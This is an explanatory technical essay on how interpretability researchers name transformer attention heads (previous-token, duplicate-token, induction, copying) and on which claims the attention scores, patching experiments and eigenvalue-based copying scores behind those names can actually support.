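# Naming attention heads by what they do: how role labels are assigned and what they establish

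## What an attention head computes, and what a role name can claim about it

Attention heads are the components of a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, that move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Layers and heads are usually numbered from zero, so head 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms a trained network's weights carry out, name many heads for what they appear to do. These role labels include previous-token head, duplicate-token head, copying head and induction head. Some labels are based on where a head attends, others on how its output affects the model's predictions or on its place in a larger mechanism, and readers can seldom tell which from the name alone.

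### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. From these vectors it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Between the embedding and the output, each position in the text has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of it that most later work on heads uses. The residual stream does no processing of its own. Each layer takes a linear projection of it, computes on the result, and adds its output back in. A layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by an MLP, a small network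 that works on each position separately. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so an early head's output can reach a head many layers later. The final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. "Reading", "writing" and "attending" are shorthand for these multiplications and additions.

### The two halves of a head

A head's work splits into two parts. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as the head receives it. The first part computes the attention pattern:

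$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. It gives a score to each pair made of the current position $i$ and a position $j$ at or before it. Softmax then turns the scores for each $i$ into positive weights that sum to one. The divisor, the square root of the head's dimension, only keeps the scores in a sensible range. The second part computes what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$:

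$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

$W_{OV}$ combines the value and output weights. It transforms source vectors in the same way at every position, and the attention weights set how much each transformed vector contributes to the sum. The part that computes the attention weights is the QK circuit, and the part that applies $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses essentially this form, without the bias terms.

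Elhage and colleagues justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only model, store all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, setting aside the normalisation steps. The complicated part of attention is therefore computing where to attend. Once that is fixed, a head computes what it writes by matrix multiplication.

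Each head works on a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can write into unrelated directions. From the second layer on, $x_j$ contains what earlier heads wrote as well as the embedding. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends, by changing its queries or keys, or what it moves, by changing its values.

### One head on four tokens

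Take the text "The Nobel Peace Prize", with one token per word. Imagine a head whose QK circuit scores the previous position 4, the current position 1 and anything further back 0 (invented numbers, with the divisor already applied). Softmax gives this attention pattern, with one row for each position doing the attending:

| | The | Nobel | Peace | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.000 | | | |
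| **Nobel** | 0.953 | 0.047 | | |
| **Peace** | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.047 | |
| **Prize** | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.920 | 0.046 |

The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it. At "Peace", the head adds 0.936 times the transformed vector of "Nobel", plus small amounts of the other two tokens' transformed vectors. Afterwards, the residual stream at "Peace" contains the word's own embedding and a transformed copy of the word before it.

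Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, build a toy mechanism on this step. Head 0.0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the following MLP layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". The table doesn't determine what $W_{OV}$ contains. If that matrix were zero, the table would be the same, but the head would write nothing and the neuron would have no mixture to respond to.

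### How researchers measure a head's contribution

Direct logit attribution works because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs and, apart from a last normalisation step, the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream. Each component therefore contributes a separate share to each logit. Researchers calculate a head's share in the logit of "Prize" by multiplying the head's output at the last position by the vector the model uses to score "Prize". They often compare two tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over the paper's sentences. Logits suit this method better than probabilities because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit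 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The method counts only a head's direct effect on the output, so in the toy "Nobel Peace" mechanism, head 0.0 could score zero for "Prize" even though the prediction depends on it.

Ablation replaces a head's output and measures how much worse the model predicts. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output, or its output on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results in practice, and suspected that later components rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is which but keeps the information that a name is present, so the ablation tests for a fairly specific contribution from the head. The result can also be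 misleading, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing head.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Copying from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, corrupting the previous-token head breaks the completion, but restoring only that head in a corrupted run does not repair it, because the neuron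 also depends on the embedding of "Peace". A result holds only for the kind of prompts tested, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or method could lead to different interpretations.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. The older terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" use the word differently, for the two halves of a single head. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit for the Mary-and-John task with 26 heads in seven classes. When they replaced the attention outside this circuit with averages, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference. They used path patching to find out which heads feed which. This method changes a head's output only along the direct route to a chosen receiver, such as the keys of one later head, and leaves every other head's input unchanged.

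### Four claims under one name

Suppose a table lists head 4.11 of GPT-2 small as a previous-token head. That entry could be short for any of four statements.

The weakest claim is a *pattern claim*, that the head attends to positions of a stated kind, here the position just before the current one. You can check it by averaging the weights next to the diagonal in tables like the one above. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random strings of tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, and heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest previous-token scores in the model. Most heads are probably less clear-cut. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a larger and more recent model, into twelve operations according to where the attended token sits. It excluded attention to the sink, a token that receives a head's weight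 when the head has no result to return. Of the remaining attention, 8.1% went to the previous token, and for the median head the best-fitting operation covered less than a quarter. So for many heads in such a model, even the pattern claim is only partly true.

An *effect claim* is a claim that a head's output raises or lowers the scores of stated tokens. A previous-token head might raise the logit of the token it attends to, or of words that often come after that token, but we can't infer either effect from its attention pattern. Two heads could both have the attention weights in the table above, with one raising the score of "Nobel" at the position of "Peace" and the other lowering it. Wang and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where "name mover" heads attend to the name "Mary" and raise its logit, while "negative name movers" attend in the same way but lower it. Attention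 patterns alone would put all of these heads in one class.

A *circuit-role claim* states that a head supplies some piece of information to later components during a stated task. The best-known case involves induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded at B's position that A came just before. An induction head uses this information to attend from the second A to B, and raises B's score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still gives this account, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same two-head mechanism in a two-layer model with one head per layer.

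A head could attend to the previous token and have a clear effect on the logits without contributing to induction. At "Peace", for example, it might attend to "Nobel" and add a vector that directly favours "Prize". If its output lay entirely in directions that no induction head's keys pick up, cutting the path between them would change nothing. Attention scores and direct logit attribution would both support the name "previous-token head", but neither would show that the head has no effect on the induction heads' keys. To establish the role of heads 2.2 and 4.11, Wang and colleagues had to patch the path from each head into the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". Both patches lowered the logit difference.

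Conversely, a head can have a circuit role and almost no direct effect, so the claims do not form a simple hierarchy. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported on small two-layer models in which the previous-token head copies token information into a new part of the residual stream and the induction head's QK circuit translates it back. Such a head might barely move any logit by itself. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that someone who missed the connection to the induction head "would totally misunderstand the role" of the earlier head.

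An *operator claim* is the most demanding of the four. It gives a rule for computing the head's attention and output from its inputs, specifies a range of inputs, and asserts that the rule predicts the head's behavior across that range and can replace the head there. For a previous-token head, the rule might be to put all the attention weight on the previous position and write a fixed linear transformation of the vector found there. Suppose a head follows this rule on English sentences and random tokens, and feeds the induction heads in both cases, but on program code attends from each line back to the start of the line above. Suppose also that it has passed every test so far because none used code. An operator claim restricted to English prose might well be true of this head, but one that covered code would be false.

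Redwood's comment describes a test of roughly the right kind, in which the researchers replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous position and measured the model's loss, its average prediction error. The substitute recovered 99% of the difference in loss caused by ablating the head. This is strong evidence for the attention half of the rule in small attention-only models. The head kept its own OV matrix, so the swap did not test any rule about what the head writes. In the same test on the induction head, a simple attention rule recovered only about 65%.

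### Which claim did anyone measure?

The four claims take very different amounts of work to support. A single pass over some text gives attention scores for every head in a model. A circuit-role claim needs a task, matched prompts and a separate intervention for each connection, and an operator claim needs a written-down rule plus a range of inputs on which it could fail. So large tables of heads tend to rely on the measurements that take the least work. This becomes a problem when a reader takes "previous-token head" in such a table to describe the whole mechanism.

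Some papers infer circuit roles from attention scores alone. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified all 192 heads of a model by four attention scores, computed on 50 short passages. It found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and five induction heads, all in layer 12, and concluded that there was a clear "pipeline" from the first group to the second. A pipeline is a circuit-role claim, and attention scores cannot show that anything in layer 12 uses what the earlier heads wrote, though the conclusion may well be right, given what other models do. Terminology can add to the confusion. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirms the "functional definition" of its previous-token heads by inspecting attention patterns, under a heading about mechanistic validation. The statement is correct because the definition is itself about attention, but a reader who sees only the word "functional" will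 probably expect evidence of more than attention.

A name can also suggest a different kind of claim from the one its inventors tested. The Mary-and-John circuit includes "S-inhibition heads", where S is the subject, John. Wang and colleagues chose the name because these heads reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, in which the same heads identify the subject and "actively suppress its logit". The heads do lower John's score relative to Mary's, but they do it by changing the name movers' attention. The account presents a circuit role as a direct effect, and someone who knew only the name could easily do the same.

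More careful papers qualify their role labels. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses the familiar names but says it does not claim that its characterisations are complete or highly accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recomputed its labels on inputs from its own task, on the grounds that a head's role depends on the input distribution. The labels agreed across draws for 77 to 87% of heads. Such qualifications tend to be left out when a table lists only a head's number and its label.

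The loss can mislead someone who ablates a listed previous-token head and expects the model to stop repeating sequences, because that expectation relies on a circuit role. If the table records only attention, the ablation may have no effect, and that failure will be little evidence about whether the label was correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for reviewing patching studies that includes confirming that what the researchers patched matches their causal claim. Role labels would benefit from the same check, starting with which of the four claims the measurement could have proved wrong.

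## Labels read from where a head attends

Much of the practice of naming heads by where they attend dates from 2019, before the circuit work on GPT-2. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an early Google language model with 144 heads, and measured where each head attended on average. BERT learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token.

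Clark and colleagues also looked for heads that follow grammar. For each word, they treated the other word that got the most attention as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner, then compared the predictions with a fixed rule such as "always pick the next word". One head picked the right verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", the best head scored 70.4% and the fixed rule 70.2%. The 70.4% is therefore weak evidence of a compound-noun head, because a head that always attends to the next word would score about the same.

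Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, turned this kind of observation into explicit rules. They studied the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on one particular relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the token just before or just after. They called it syntactic if its accuracy on a grammatical relation was at least 10% higher than that of always choosing the relation's most common relative position. They also found a first-layer head that attended to rare words. In a model trained on subtitles, it attended most to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that had a reasonably uncommon one.

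Voita and colleagues then trained the model to switch off as many encoder heads as possible. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be switched off, and when 17 heads remained, those heads still covered all the functions on the list. So the labels pick out heads that matter for translation, though the experiment does not show that the heads matter because of the attention patterns they are named for.

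These two papers measure position differently. Clark and colleagues average the weight on the previous token, while Voita and colleagues count how often some position gets the largest weight. A head that always puts 0.3 on the previous token and spreads the rest thinly over dozens of others passes Voita and colleagues' 90% rule, but its average is far below those of the four BERT heads. A head that puts all its weight on the previous token at 60% of positions, and none on it at the rest, averages 0.6 but fails the 90% rule. The two measures are easy to confuse. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) first describes the 90% rule as requiring 90% of a head's attention to lie nearby, which is much stricter, and later states it correctly.

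### Three scores on repeated random tokens

Work on GPT-style models mostly uses three scores, and usually computes them on a random string of $L$ tokens followed by the same string again. The repetition puts every target at a known distance. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a token simply because that token would plausibly come next. Olsson and colleagues chose random strings to rule this out, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives much the same reason.

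Number the positions from 1 to $2L$, with the special start token that many models receive at position 0. $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, as before. The scores are then

$$\text{previous-token} = \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{i=1}^{2L} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate-token} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\,i-L}$$

$$\text{induction} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L-1} A_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

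The duplicate-token score measures attention from a token in the second copy of a repeated sequence to the same token in the first. The induction score, which many papers call the prefix-matching score, measures attention to the token right after that earlier occurrence. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses the duplicate-token formula but computes its previous-token score on its ordinary input texts. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the induction formula with strings of 1,000 common tokens.

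Papers don't always use the same name for the same attention target, or the same offset for the same score. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is where a duplicate-token head attends, and calls it "anti-induction". Olsson and colleagues describe their prefix-matching score as the average attention to the tokens that "preceded" the current token in earlier repeats, while later papers use the token that followed it. A textbook induction head would score low under the first definition and high under the second.

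### A worked example

Take the sequence A B C D A B C D, so $L = 4$, with a start token in front. Suppose that at the second B, position 6, a head has these attention weights:

| Target | Position | Weight | Score it counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0 | 0.15 | none |
| First B | 2 | 0.10 | duplicate-token |
| First C | 3 | 0.70 | induction |
| Preceding A | 5 | 0.05 | previous-token |

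Each weight is averaged into a different score. The 0.70 is one of three terms in the induction score, so it contributes 0.70/3 ≈ 0.233. The 0.10 is one of four terms in the duplicate-token score and contributes 0.025. The 0.05 is one of eight terms in the previous-token score and contributes about 0.006. If the other rows in the second copy have the same weights at the same distances, the induction score is 0.70 and the duplicate-token score is 0.10.

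The previous-token score also depends on the first copy, where no token has appeared before. If the head puts all its weight on the start token there, the row for the first A adds 1.0 to the sum, because the start token is the previous token. The score is then (1.0 + 4 × 0.05)/8 = 0.15, three times the weight the head puts on the previous token at any position in the second copy. With strings of 100 tokens, the same behaviour gives 0.03, so this particular distortion disappears in tests of a realistic length.

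With a threshold of 0.5, this is only an induction head. With a threshold of 0.1, it is also a duplicate-token head and, in this very short test, a previous-token head. With a threshold of 0.8, it has no label unless the researcher leaves out the start token and rescales the other weights to sum to one. The 0.70 then becomes 0.70/0.85, or 0.82, and the head is an induction head again. This choice is realistic because TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, part of a popular software library for studying language models, has options to exclude the start token and the current token when it compares a head with its three built-in patterns.

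The offset matters even more. If you took "preceded" literally, the target for the second B would be the first A, at position 1. The head puts no weight there, so its score would be zero. But under a rule like that of Voita and colleagues, the weight of 0.70 would matter only because it is the largest in its row. The head would pass with 100%, and so would one that put 0.30 on the first C and less on everything else.

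### Where to put the threshold

Some heads are clear cases under almost any rule. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from that year, on strings of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher for prefix matching, and some reached 0.98. It is the heads in between that cause trouble. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, the 2026 paper on average attention, lists induction scores for some heads of GPT-2 small beside the roles that earlier work gave them:

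| Head | Induction score | Role label |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.93 | induction |
| 6.9 | 0.92 | induction |
| 7.10 | 0.90 | induction |
| 9.9 | 0.45 | name mover |
| 9.6 | 0.44 | name mover |
| 10.0 | 0.35 | name mover |
| 10.6 | 0.28 | backup name mover |
| 10.10 | 0.15 | backup name mover |

Three of these heads would count as induction heads at a threshold of 0.5, and six would at 0.3. The extra three are the name movers from the Mary-and-John task. Their scores are real measurements, so it would be odd to call either label a mistake. A name mover can put a good deal of attention on the induction target in a random string and still be more usefully labeled by what it does with names.

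The choice of threshold would matter less if there were a clear gap between high and low scores. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) recomputed the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction scores, using 128 sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. Three heads had duplicate-token scores far above the rest, so almost any sensible threshold would find the same three. The previous-token and induction scores fell off gradually, so the number of heads given those labels depends a lot on the threshold. The paper also scored "identity heads" by their average attention to the current token, which none of the three standard scores measures.

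What counts as a high score also depends on context length, because a head with few tokens to choose from will put a large weight on any one of them by chance. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention and found that, to count as above chance at the 1% level, a weight had to reach 0.72 in a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 in a context of 8, and 0.16 in a context of 16. The 0.70 in the worked example would just miss the threshold with 4 tokens and pass easily with 8 or 16. In long contexts even a small weight can be above chance, so passing the threshold shows that the head attends to a position more than random attention would, but not that it puts most of its attention there.

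The standard test sequence also misses some heads. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, describes induction heads in a model's middle layers that match things similar to the current token as well as exact copies. The induction score measures only exact matching, so it doesn't track this "fuzzy" behaviour. A low score on random tokens is therefore weak evidence against a broader kind of induction.

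The opposite problem arises when a head is named for its attention at a few positions in one kind of prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2 (9B) continues sums in which every answer is one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". They found a group of heads that attend from each answer to the "=" just before it, and named them previous-token heads. Path patching had already shown that these heads feed later heads that matter for the task, so attention was not the only evidence for their role. But they attended to the previous token only "at certain positions". One of these heads could therefore have a low average previous-token score without either result being wrong.

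### When syntactic heads are also local heads

Pande and colleagues wanted a single score for every kind of pattern, together with a statistical test. For each role they define a set of target tokens, which they call a sieve. The sieve for a local head is the tokens within a distance of about two, and the sieve for a direct-object head is whatever tokens stand in that relation to the current one. The score is

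$$\beta = \frac{\text{average attention per token in the sieve}}{\text{average attention per token in the whole input}}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly gets a score of 1 on every sieve. Pande and colleagues gave a head a role if its mean score for that role was significantly above 3 in a one-tailed test at the 5% level, using 1,000 inputs. They tested each role separately, so one head could have several. Using a significance test was an improvement on using averages alone, because attention varies widely between sentences and a few extreme inputs can pull a sample average above the threshold.

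This standard is still lenient. In an input of 100 tokens, a one-token sieve reaches a score of 3 with 3% of the head's attention, and a five-token local sieve needs 15%. Because the hypothesis is about the mean, a head that follows the pattern very strongly on a minority of inputs can pass. A small p-value shows that the mean is reliably above 3, but not that the head has the role on most sentences.

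On versions of BERT trained for four different language tasks, an average of 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, with a range of 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, so a head that does only one job can pass both tests. The overlap therefore doesn't show that most syntactic heads do two jobs. For example, according to the BERT figures from Clark and colleagues, the next word is the right partner for an adjective 68.3% of the time. In a 20-token input, a head that always attends to the next word would have an average score of about 0.683 × 20 = 13.7 on the adjective relation. This is far above the threshold of 3, so the head would count as syntactic without any sensitivity to grammar.

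Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to syntactically related words often being close together. The correlation between the local and syntactic scores, from 0.73 to 0.85 across the four tasks, fits that explanation. Their test cannot separate syntactic heads from merely local ones because it compares a head with uniform attention, which a positional head easily beats. The older comparison with a fixed offset is better. The direct-object head in BERT beat its best offset by more than 46 percentage points, so at least some syntactic heads are not just local heads. One could also score only word pairs more than two tokens apart, where the local pattern no longer helps.

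### How much can token type predict?

Another explanation for an attention pattern is that the head has learned which tokens usually go together. On English text, a head might attend from "States" to "United" because of the words themselves, wherever they appear. Each occurrence of "United States" would then raise its previous-token score. Scoring the head on random tokens instead of ordinary text removes most of this effect.

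*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* builds a null model out of this idea, that is, a description of what a head would do if nothing but token type mattered. For each pair of types $s$ and $t$, it measures $W_{st}$, the average attention that a token of type $s$ gives to type $t$ when $t$ is present. To predict the attention in a particular text, it rescales these averages so that they sum to one over the types in that text. In the simple case where no type occurs twice,

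$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}$$

Suppose the text is "the United States" and the averages for "States" are 0.6 for "United", 0.1 for "the" and 0.1 for "States" itself (invented numbers). Dividing each by their sum gives predicted weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which would be the same if "United" came before "the". The paper combines these weights with the average vector the head moves from each token type, then measures how far the predicted output deviates from the real one as one minus their cosine similarity. To rank whole heads, it averages the outputs for each current-token type over many texts before comparing them.

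Three induction heads were among the 20 GPT-2 heads with the largest deviation, which makes sense because an induction head's target depends on what followed a token earlier in the same text. Four duplicate-token heads and four previous-token heads were near the bottom. Duplicate-token heads attend to tokens of the same type as the current one, so type alone predicts their attention almost perfectly. The result for previous-token heads is less obvious, since the null model doesn't use token order and predicts their attention badly in any single text. But these errors cancel when averaged over a corpus. The average attention of a head that always attends one place back reflects which words tend to come before which, and the null model already includes that information.

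A low deviation doesn't count against the label "previous-token head", but it means we can't tell from the head's average behaviour whether it follows position or has memorised pairs of words. Distinguishing the two requires random tokens or a comparison within single texts. A high deviation doesn't establish any particular label. The top 20 heads by deviation also included several with no known role, as well as name movers, whose deviation came more from the context-dependent content of the vectors they moved than from unusual attention.

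Checkpoints from the training of Pythia, a public family of models, give some reason to trust the measure. Up to about step 100, replacing the heads' outputs with the null model's predictions barely changed the loss. The replacement covered only positions where the current token was one of the 1,000 most common types. In the 160-million-parameter model, deviation had no significant correlation with the induction score through step 256, but the correlation rose to 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 around the time induction heads form. Early in training, "attends according to token type" therefore describes almost everything these heads do, and more specific names become useful only later.

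### Attention to the start token

When a head's usual target is absent, its attention in many models goes to a sink, typically a token that carries little information about the text. In BERT this is often the separator token, [SEP]. Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would get about 1/64. They suggested that heads attend to [SEP] as a "no-op", a way to do nothing. Their direct-object head supported this idea, since words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. They also calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to [SEP] would change the model's loss very little.

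GPT-style models tend to use attention to the first token as a no-op. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes induction heads in a two-layer model that often attend to the first token if the current token has not appeared before. Ye and colleagues note that researchers commonly interpret attention to the start token as a no-op.

When naming heads, it is best to treat attention to a start token or delimiter as a resting state. An induction head may be idle for most of a passage with few repeated phrases, so averaging its attention over ordinary text could make it look like a start-token head, while testing it on repeated random tokens would show that it is an induction head. Labelling methods that ignore this can give many heads the same label. Pande and colleagues gave an average of 73.4% of BERT's heads a "delimiter" role for attending to [SEP]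 or to BERT's opening token. Many of those heads also had other roles, and for them "delimiter head" may mean little more than that the head is often idle.

However, a head that attends to the start token is not always inactive. The study of average attention found that heads 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7 of GPT-2 small attend to the start token and carry information about its position to the current token. For these heads and two similar ones, 90% to 99% of the variation in output for a given token type lay in the directions GPT-2 uses for position. A head is inactive only if it also writes little or nothing useful, which its attention pattern can't show.

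### Is attention an explanation?

The BERT and translation papers came out during a broader argument about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace started it with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which studied recurrent text models, an older design than the transformer. They reported that attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account instead of swapping the weights for one input at a time. When they trained models to have different attention but similar predictions, the new attention patterns did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. They argued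 that the earlier results had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

This dispute mostly doesn't affect pattern claims. A head that puts 0.70 of its attention on the first C does so whether or not the prediction depends on that attention. But the dispute gives one more reason not to infer an effect claim from attention alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues offered a partial remedy in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They measured the length of what each source token adds to a head's output, $\lVert A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j \rVert$ in the notation used here, instead of the attention weight alone. In BERT, the vectors $W_{OV} x_j$ for special tokens such as [SEP] were short, which cancelled much of the effect of their large attention weights. This agrees with the no-op idea and with the small gradients Clark and colleagues had found.

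The correction can change which token looks important. In the worked example, suppose the transformed vector for the first C has length 0.2 and the one for the first B has length 4. Their contributions are then 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.10 × 4 = 0.40. By attention this is clearly an induction head, but more of its output comes from the earlier copy of B. A vector's length does not reveal its content, however. Head 1.2 of GPT-2 small usually attends to the token just before the current one, so it would normally be called a "previous-token head", but it mainly moves that token's position in the text. A value norm would confirm that the head writes something, but you would have to look at the vector's direction to see that it isn't the previous word's identity.

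## Labels read from what a head writes

A head's OV weights determine what it adds to the residual stream once it attends to a token, and researchers can translate that addition into changes in the logits. Start with the embedding of "Monday", multiply it by $W_{OV}$, then multiply the result by $W_U$, the matrix of vectors the model uses to score tokens. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside normalisation, the number is what the head would add to that token's logit if it put all its attention on a position containing only the embedding of "Monday". Repeating this for every token gives the OV token matrix

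$$M = (W_U W_{OV} W_E)^{\top}$$

where $W_E$ holds all the embeddings. The entry $M_{st}$ is what attending to token $s$ adds to the logit of token $t$. Most papers write the matrix without the transpose, so that each attended token has a column instead of a row. The eigenvalues are the same either way.

For GPT-2 this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look for patterns in it instead of reading it through. Here is the "Monday" row for three imaginary heads, cut down to three tokens:

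| Head | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Suppressing | −3.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Mapping | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

A copying head has large positive entries on the diagonal, where the input and output tokens are the same. A suppressing head has its most negative entries there, as *Copy Suppression* (2023) found for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. A mapping head has its largest entries off the diagonal, at pairs of tokens that share a consistent relation, such as each day and the next.

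Some heads fall between these types. In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Such a head copies these features, but attending to "she" might raise "her" more than "she", so its diagonal wouldn't stand out.

Later work often passes the embedding through the model's first MLP layer before applying $W_{OV}$, since heads in later layers receive tokens that this MLP has already processed. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) calls this the effective OV circuit.

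### A copying score from eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues wanted one number for how much a head copies, and chose one based on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the token matrix is a weighted combination of tokens that comes out as a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. Very roughly, it might be a group of plural words that make one another more likely. The score is

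$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the numerator is always real. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones and score near 0. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads scored as clearly copying, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the weights by hand.

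A high score doesn't guarantee that every token promotes itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the score is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1, the maximum. But attending to the first token adds only 1 to that token's logit and 3 to the second token's. The matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3 and also scores 1, although attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues knew that such matrices exist and described positive eigenvalues as meaning "copying on average".

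The eigenvalues sum to the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the score's numerator measures how much tokens promote themselves in total. A large entry away from the diagonal doesn't reduce it. For the same reason, the score can miss a mapping head. Suppose that for each day of the week, a head raises the next day's logit by 1, with Sunday leading back to Monday, and does nothing else. The diagonal is all zeros and the seven eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle. The score is therefore exactly 0, which doesn't distinguish this perfect successor head from noise.

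The score can also change without any change in the model's predictions. With a two-token vocabulary, a head that adds 1 to the logit of whichever token it attends to scores 1. If the head also subtracts 2 from every logit, softmax gives the same probabilities, but the eigenvalues become 1 and −3 and the score falls to −0.5. Subtracting each row's mean before computing the eigenvalues removes the problem. Olsson and colleagues centred logits in this way when they measured heads' effects on predictions.

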